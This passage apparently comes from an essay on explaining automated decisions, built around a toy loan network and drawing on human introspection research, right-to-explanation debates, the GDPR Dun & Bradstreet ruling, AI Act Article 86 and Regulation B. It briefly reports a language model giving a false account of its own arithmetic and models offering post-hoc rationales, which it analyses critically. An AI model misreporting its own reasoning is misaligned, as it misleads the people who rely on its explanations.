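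The vector also describes a neuron's behaviour over the whole sample, so it is the same for every applicant. To explain one refusal, someone would have to add which units were active for that applicant and how the output unit used them. Even then, the result would be a reason for believing something about the applicant. A lender who believes she won't repay still needs a goal, such as avoiding losses, to have a reason for refusing the loan.

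The method has one further use that bears on how networks come to have the representations they do. Hornischer and Leitgeb turned the strengths into a training objective by adding the term

Σ e^(−strength of output neuron d for "the label is d")

to the usual one, with the sum running over all the labels. Training then rewards output neurons for being strong evidence of the right label. With this term, the rate at which they could turn LeNet's predictions towards a chosen digit rose to between 60% and 80% for every digit. The network also became harder to fool. When they altered images slightly to cause mistakes, it kept an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 69.9% for a network trained without the term, and with larger alterations 44.6% compared with 27.1%.

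Unlike the lender's objective, this one has a term that its designers describe in terms of reasons. But the term rewards strong evidence of any kind. In the pneumonia study, a history of asthma was evidence that a patient would survive, so even with the extra term, training on those records would reward a network for using that history.

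## Human reason-giving as a comparison

When a loan officer says "your debts are too large for your income", most people assume she is describing how she reached her decision. Psychologists have found many situations in which people sincerely give such explanations but are mistaken. If we accept human explanations anyway, it may seem unfair to demand better ones from a neural network.

### Identical stockings

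*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

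The quality of the stockings may explain why someone liked the pair she chose, but not why she chose it over the pair beside it, because the two didn't differ.

The same article reports several other small experiments. In some, people overlooked an influence, and in others they reported one that had no detectable effect.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Actual effect | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
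| Name a detergent | Whether people had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" | Cues like this one raised the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average | Almost nobody mentioned the words unprompted |
| Rate a teacher's looks, accent and mannerisms | Whether he seemed warm or cold | Most people found them attractive in the warm version and irritating in the cold one | Their liking for him had not affected the ratings |
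| Rate the emotional impact of a scene from a novel | Whether it described a baby's messy crib | None | 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact |
| Rate a documentary | Whether a power saw was running outside | None | 55% of those who heard the saw said it lowered a rating |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour by applying a common-sense theory of what influences what. The crib experiment is good evidence for this. People who had read the scene without the description predicted that the description would have increased the scene's impact. Their predictions closely matched the mistaken reports of people who had read the description, so the researchers learned nothing from those reports that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

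On this view, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. A loan officer who refuses an applicant with enormous debts is probably right to cite the debts, but a bystander would have given the same explanation.

Cue tests on language models use much the same design, but researchers can run the model again without the cue, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups. About half the people who said "Tide" after seeing the cue would probably have said it anyway, so some of those who explained that their mother used Tide may have been right.

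The studies have other limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. The people who chose stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People might also do better if they were trained to attend to a decision while making it.

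An early reply objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. It also reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes. Someone might accurately remember comparing the stockings one by one and liking the last pair best, without knowing that the order had influenced her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less useful to someone affected by a decision. An applicant would want to know whether her form's place in the pile had changed the outcome, however well the officer remembered reading it.

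### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about 13% of these switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who later said they had suspected something.

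Some of the participants' reasons could not have produced the original choice. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues also found that explanations of switched photographs were about as specific, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices, so a listener would have had trouble telling them apart.

This effect, known as choice blindness, leaves open whether people could have explained their original choices, because nobody asked them to before the switch. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interview that guided some participants back through the moment of choosing. Those participants detected 80% of the switches, while participants without the interview detected 33%. So people may have more access to their decisions than they use when simply asked why.

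The most extreme cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right half. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw goes with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

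The speaking half of the patient's brain had apparently not seen the snow, so it made up a reason that fitted what it knew. Later work complicates this picture of two isolated halves. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in view, in speech or with either hand. The snow experiment shows what people can do when they lack the relevant information, but most people's brains have not had the connection between the halves cut. The patient's explanation is more like a post-hoc rationale that a model writes by guessing from its own answer than like the output of a tool such as LIME, which can at least rerun the system it is explaining.

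### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Judges and officials give reasons for their decisions, but these don't describe the mental processes behind them. How much a loan officer likes an applicant in the first few seconds may strongly influence the decision, and a well-dressed applicant may do better than an unshaven one. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if stated reasons are good enough from people, similar reasons should be good enough from machines. They still think people should have a right to an explanation, but they oppose requiring access to a system's inner workings, especially where this would mean replacing an accurate system with a less accurate one.

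There is also evidence that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Bonezzi (2022) points out that recruiters and doctors often make decisions without explaining them. According to The Psychologist, Bonezzi's team thinks people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions better.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes the related claim that a language model can explain what it said in the way a person does. A person asked why she said something gives reasons that would make sense of it, rather than describing her neurons. Choi thinks neither has transparent access to its own mechanism, so both can explain themselves only at the level of content. He presents this as how things seem and cites no experiments on people to support it.

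Choi is right that a list of activations would be a poor answer to "Why did you say that?" But an explanation in terms of content, such as numbers, can still be true or false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one was false. Choi counts a justification as correct if it is consistent with the structure of its domain. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim would count as correct, and so would a lender's explanation that an applicant's debts were too high, even if the lender had ignored them.

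Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes the demand for more transparency mistaken. He says the hidden part of human decision-making is fairly stable and similar from person to person, and we have long experience of what it can lead to. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Their hidden processes might produce new forms of discrimination, or new ways of hiding it, and a plausible explanation would make these harder to notice.

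Hill asserts more than he demonstrates that human decision-making is uniform. The loan network does illustrate his worry, though. An applicant who suspects a loan officer of prejudice or a bad mood knows roughly what to look for, but she would be unlikely to suspect that a long residence cancels out a steady income only when debt is high. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, but only for certain kinds of situation.

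### Reasons that become true

Uwe Peters questions the argument's other claim, that people are equally opaque. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, he draws on the idea that when people state their reasons, they often make a commitment as well as a report.

Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she soon afterwards hires someone with just as little experience, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters thinks that people learn to avoid such criticism by making their later decisions fit the reasons they have given. Even if experience played no part in the first rejection, giving it as the reason may therefore lead her to consider it in the next one, which makes her explanation a better guide to her decisions.

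Follow-up studies of choice blindness offer some support. When people later saw the same pairs of faces, they tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another study Peters cites, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which side of a political question they had supported. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and their views were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the false answer. These results show people sticking to a choice or an opinion, but they don't show that a reason which had played no part in one decision began to guide decisions about new cases.

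In an experiment on hiring, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to assess men and women for the job of police chief. Participants tended to treat whichever credentials a man had, such as being streetwise or well educated, as the ones the job required. When they committed themselves to criteria before learning an applicant's gender, this discrimination disappeared. A stated reason therefore seems to constrain people best when they state it in advance, because someone who gives a reason after each decision can keep changing her criteria.

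Peters also argues that if people's stated reasons were usually wrong, we would hear constant complaints of inconsistency, and we don't. This is weaker evidence, because a person has to see several decisions to notice that they conflict, and a refused applicant normally sees only the decision in her own case.

Self-regulation can also make an explanation accurate by making the decisions worse. Suppose a loan officer follows the loan network's policy by instinct. She refuses the applicant (1,0,1) and tells her that the reason was high debt. This leaves out the long residence, which mattered just as much. If the officer now governs herself by what she said, she will refuse everyone with high debt. Only one of her eight possible decisions changes, and it is the neighbour, (1,0,0), who loses her loan. The officer's explanation is now a reliable guide to her later decisions, but the first applicant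 still got an incomplete account of her refusal. (Peters accepts that nobody can change the cause of a past decision.)

### When a model's stated reason affects what it does next

Peters considers systems in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. In his example, the explanation is that a system assesses prisoners by age, when it actually uses ethnicity. If the two are correlated, the explanation will predict some decisions correctly, but it will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A person who gave the same wrong explanation might start to rely on age. Peters adds that letting the explanation control the decision system would usually defeat the purpose, because simple rules would replace the complicated model that people chose for its accuracy.

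A language model is different because the text it has already written affects what it writes next. Inserting a line of reasoning removed Einstein from most of a model's lists of great scientists. If the lender's model writes that it refused the applicant because of her debt, and then assesses her neighbour in the same conversation, that statement may well affect the second decision. So Peters's contrast doesn't hold within a single conversation, though it does when the lender assesses each applicant separately.

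The lender could change this by saving the model's stated reasons and including them in every later prompt. It could also train the model on them, since counterfactual reflection training shows that stated considerations can change a model's later behaviour. A stated reason can therefore have a lasting effect on a model, but someone else has to arrange it, whereas the recruiter can remember what she said on her own.

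It is also less clear that a model would reject a bad reason, since DeepSeek-R1 followed the absurd reason about Einstein even more readily than the plausible one. A person who noticed herself acting on such a reason could reject it, and other people would expect her to. Self-regulation makes explanations trustworthy only if the speaker can withdraw a reason as well as follow it.

### What surrounds a human explanation

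When a loan officer explains a decision, people rely on shared concepts as well as her introspection. If she says that an applicant's income is "unstable", the applicant understands the concept well enough to know that a permanent job would help. The hidden unit h1 can predict the decision just as well, but it doesn't correspond to any concept that she and the applicant share.

The applicant can also ask whether a guarantor would make a difference, or why a neighbour with the same debt got a loan. The officer may have to defend her answer or admit a mistake, and her employer can discipline her if she keeps giving false reasons. Unlike a saliency map or a set of Shapley values, a language model can answer follow-up questions, although each new answer needs checking too. Retraining may correct the model's behaviour, but the prospect of retraining doesn't deter it, so any penalty meant to deter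 false reasons has to fall on the lender.

Machines are more consistent than people. The loan network gives the same form the same score every time, whereas an officer may be more generous at some times of day than others. More importantly, an engineer can change one entry on the applicant's form and run the network again, but nobody can ask the officer to reconsider the same form with no memory of having seen it. Being able to run this test is a reason to ask more of machines, even if people aren't transparent. If a lender can easily find out whether residence changed the network's decision, it should check, even if its staff could never have discovered this about themselves.

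The experiments on people count against requiring a system to give a complete and accurate account of its own processing before anyone may use it, since nobody could meet that standard. But it doesn't follow that machine explanations meet the standard people do meet. Zerilli has suggested that explanations of a machine's decisions should predict its further decisions at least as well as human explanations predict human ones. When Peters replied in 2022, he knew of no study that had made that comparison.

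Existing figures don't allow a fair comparison between people and models, because the influences tested were too different. Nobody in the stocking study mentioned position, but they had no reason to suspect it had influenced them. DeepSeek-R1 often acknowledged the cues that changed its answers, but many of those cues were plain statements in its prompt. A fair test would give the same loan applications to loan officers and a model, and ask both for their reasons. Other people would then use those reasons to predict decisions on new applications, including some that differed only in length of residence.

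## Reasons owed to people affected by a decision

The refused applicant could use a true explanation in several ways. If the lender had recorded her debt wrongly, she could have the mistake corrected. If the record was right, she could pay off the debt and apply again, or object that a long residence shouldn't count against anyone. She might also want to know that the lender hadn't refused her at random. If the lender told her only that its system predicts defaults better than its staff do, that would not help with any of this, even if it were true.

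### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to decision-makers' rules. For example, an applicant advocates for herself when she pays off a debt because she knows that lenders count it, or when she gets a past mistake corrected.

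On Vredenburgh's account, a right limits the discretion of decision-makers. To establish one, she has to show that it is necessary to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, in this case opacity, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Someone who dislikes a café's loyalty scheme can go to another café, but most people need an employer and a bank.

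The condition about the downsides of explaining is the easiest to dispute. A lender that had to explain every refusal might switch to a less accurate system and turn away some people who would have repaid, and those people also have a strong interest in the decision. Some philosophers think this loss of accuracy is unavoidable where nobody can list the criteria in advance, as when a company hires for a new kind of job. If they are right, a person or machine that had to give a true and checkable explanation would need to use simpler criteria than the best decision requires.

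Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Vredenburgh wants explanations that are both causal and normative. For the loan network, the lender can easily read the causal part off eight rows. Taylor's objection has more force against the normative part, since no weight in the network shows why a long residence should count against anybody, though the applicant can ask the lender why it should.

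Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want something done about the harm rather than an explanation, and that outside audits might serve them better. An audit of the loan network could show how it treats long-term residents, which would help people who never complain. But this applicant still wouldn't learn which answer on her form led to the refusal.

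### Whether accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should prefer an accurate system to an explainable one where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes. Doctors have often lacked that understanding. For example, they have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without being sure how it works. A less accurate system would miss some patients' diseases and send other patients for unnecessary tests, and London thinks the duty to prevent such harm outweighs the wish for an explanation.

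Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma also hold that reliability justifies using a system, though they require more than a good test score to establish it. A program that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts know that the shape of a face isn't a reliable sign of criminality. Maya Krishnan adds that one can detect discrimination by comparing a system's outcomes for different groups, without explaining any individual outcome.

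The comparison with medicines works less well for loans. A drug trial shows what happened to patients who took the drug and to similar patients who didn't. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not what the people it refused would have done, so its accuracy figures are least informative about applicants like this one. Unlike a patient offered a drug that nobody can explain, the applicant also can't opt out of the decision.

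Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies to London and the others on their own terms by asking what happens to final decisions when people use an accurate system. In one experiment he cites, participants had to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate.

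So a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that in most experiments, showing people attributions or counterfactuals made little difference to their performance. He points out that those participants also became no better at predicting the system, which suggests that the explanations gave them no understanding of it. In a few studies, explanations designed for the task reduced over-reliance. He may be right that good explanations would improve decisions, but this is still largely a prediction.

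His argument about correcting mistakes fits the applicant's case better. She can accept every fact in her file and still object to how the system combined them, but only if she knows how it did so. Publishing the system's aims, error rates and known biases would let people protest against the system as a whole, but it wouldn't show whether the system went wrong in her case.

Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes would give no reason to reject an opaque system that led to better results. He therefore also relies on arguments that don't depend on outcomes, including Vredenburgh's. Another comes from Seth Lazar, who argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that exercising this power legitimately requires explanations even when people use it for the common good.

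### Letting a person make the refusals

Buijsman thinks organisations can still use opaque systems as long as someone can explain the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Every customer with a rejected claim can then get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

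Suppose the lender copies this arrangement. The network's approvals go through automatically, and a loan officer reviews everyone else. The officer refuses the applicant because of her high debt and tells her so. But the neighbour, who has the same income and debt, got her loan without an officer seeing her form. If the applicant asks why the neighbour was treated differently, the officer's reason doesn't answer her question. They were treated differently because the applicant's long residence counted against her in the network's assessment, so her form went to an officer.

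The arrangement is still an improvement, because a person has considered the applicant's case and can listen to her reply. It works best if the people the system approves would also have met the standards that employees apply to everyone else.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered much of that question in a case about a phone contract.

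In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

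An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK took the city to another court. That court's expert thought she should receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The agency objected that it had trade secrets to protect.

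The agency had only supplied a score, and the phone operator had refused the contract. An earlier ruling, SCHUFA, covers this situation. The law firm Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that credit scoring itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An agency must provide this explanation even if its system is complex. For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested that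 the national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The ruling also addressed the contradiction in CK's file by requiring the agency to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had sent her. If the agency claims that material is a trade secret, it must hand that material to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

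The words "actually applied" matter most here, because they require a faithful explanation. A plausible letter about equal weighting would not be enough if the agency had weighted the data differently. For the refused applicant, the lender might write:

> An automated system refused your loan application. It used three facts: your steady income, your high debt and your long residence. Among people with high debt, it approves only those with a steady income and a short residence. You would have got the loan with low debt or with a short residence. Without a steady income, it would still have refused you.

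Every sentence in the notice agrees with the network's table. The notice describes the network's decisions but not its hidden units, so it would be equally true of the second loan network. That seems acceptable, since the CJEU didn't ask for a description of every step.

The lender can report every change that would have altered the result when there are three inputs, but with 46 it would have to select some, and the judgment doesn't specify which. A lender that preferred not to discuss residence could report only that low debt would have changed the result. It would still have to tell the applicant that it had used her length of residence, but she would probably assume that this had counted in her favour.

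### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates its own right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies by Agent Liability EU, the right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if another company built the system.

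The right's start date is harder to determine. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponed many obligations for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. The recitals to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

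Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception postpones the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in the category that includes credit assessment. None of the exceptions covers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so going by the timetable, the right already applies.

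The postponed sections contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 no credit system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The postponed sections also require a system's provider to give its customers the information they need for such explanations. A lender that bought its network might therefore have to explain decisions before the seller has to help. Until a court or an amendment settles the question, it is unclear whether people can use the right now or only from December 2027.

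Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Where the network decides alone, the applicant would mostly rely on the GDPR. The article adds more when a person makes the decision with a system's help. If it did apply to her refusal, the lender might write:

> An automated system scored your application, and we refused it because the score was too low. No member of staff reviewed the decision. The main elements of the decision were your high debt and your long residence.

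This is also true, but it is less useful than the GDPR notice because it doesn't tell her that changing either element would have been enough. If an officer had seen the score before deciding, the lender would also have to describe how far the officer had relied on it, and people's reports about such influences are often wrong.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Citing internal policies or telling the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender would therefore break the rule by saying "Your score was 0 and we require 2", even though that accurately describes what the network did.

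The regulation's official interpretation adds that the lender must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. Its example is the age of a car. It also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice for the refused applicant could be very short:

> Principal reasons for refusal: high debt; length of residence.

Both reasons are correct, since changing either fact would have reversed the decision. But the second would almost certainly mislead her. Most people would take it to mean that she hadn't lived at her address long enough, so she might stay there for years and get the same refusal. The official interpretation permits this wording, since it doesn't require a lender to describe how a factor counted against someone and gives "length of residence" as an acceptable phrase. Writing "long residence" instead would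 solve the problem.

The lender can also choose how to identify the principal reasons, because the interpretation accepts more than one method. If the lender used Shapley values and compared her with the average applicant, debt would come first and residence second. If it compared her with a blank form instead, only residence would count against her. A lender could choose whichever comparison produced the more ordinary-looking reason. Checking which single changes would have reversed the decision avoids this problem, at least in a case as simple as hers.

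In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, issued guidance telling lenders that they must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complicated for them to understand. A year later, further guidance warned them not to tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check whether either of these is still in force. But the duty comes from the regulation itself, which requires specific reasons and has no exception for complex models.

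### Policy, causes and justification

A notice can report the organisation's policy, the causes of the system's output, or a justification for the outcome. The statements below are invented, except the second, which is true of the loan network.

| Content | What the lender might write | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | "We lend to people who are likely to repay." | Read the lender's instructions to its staff and engineers |
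| Causes | "With low debt or a short residence, you would have got the loan." | Change the entry and run the network again |
| Justification | "Borrowers with high debt and a long residence default unusually often." | Examine repayment records |

Each of these statements can be true when the others are false. The lender may sincerely want to lend to people who will repay, but use a network that is bad at identifying them. If the pattern about residence is only an accident of the records, the statement of causes would be accurate but the justification would be false.

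The legal rules mainly require the lender to state what caused the decision. Regulation B does not allow the lender merely to cite its policy. Under the GDPR, the lender's principles matter only if the system applied them. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these provisions expressly requires the lender to show that a long residence is a good reason to refuse anyone, and the official interpretation of Regulation B comes close to ruling out such a requirement.

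Duties to give reasons are easier to meet than the word "reasons" suggests. The "principal reasons" that Regulation B requires in a notice are explanatory reasons, so a lender can comply even if Graff is right that explanation tools don't reveal a system's own reasons.

*Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that a good explanation requires motivating reasons, which explanation tools can't provide, whereas a justification requires only normative reasons. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This standard makes sense for a lender deciding whether to use a network at all, since the lender should care most about whether the network's policy is good.

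If a lender only had to justify refusing a loan, it could cite the applicant's high debt and never mention her residence, even if that also affected the decision. She first needs to know what caused the refusal, and then why the lender thinks those causes are good grounds for it. Vredenburgh defends roughly this combination.

Only the lender can supply the second part. It would need evidence of how often people with a steady income, high debt and a long residence fail to repay. Its recent records won't contain any, because the network refuses everyone in that group.
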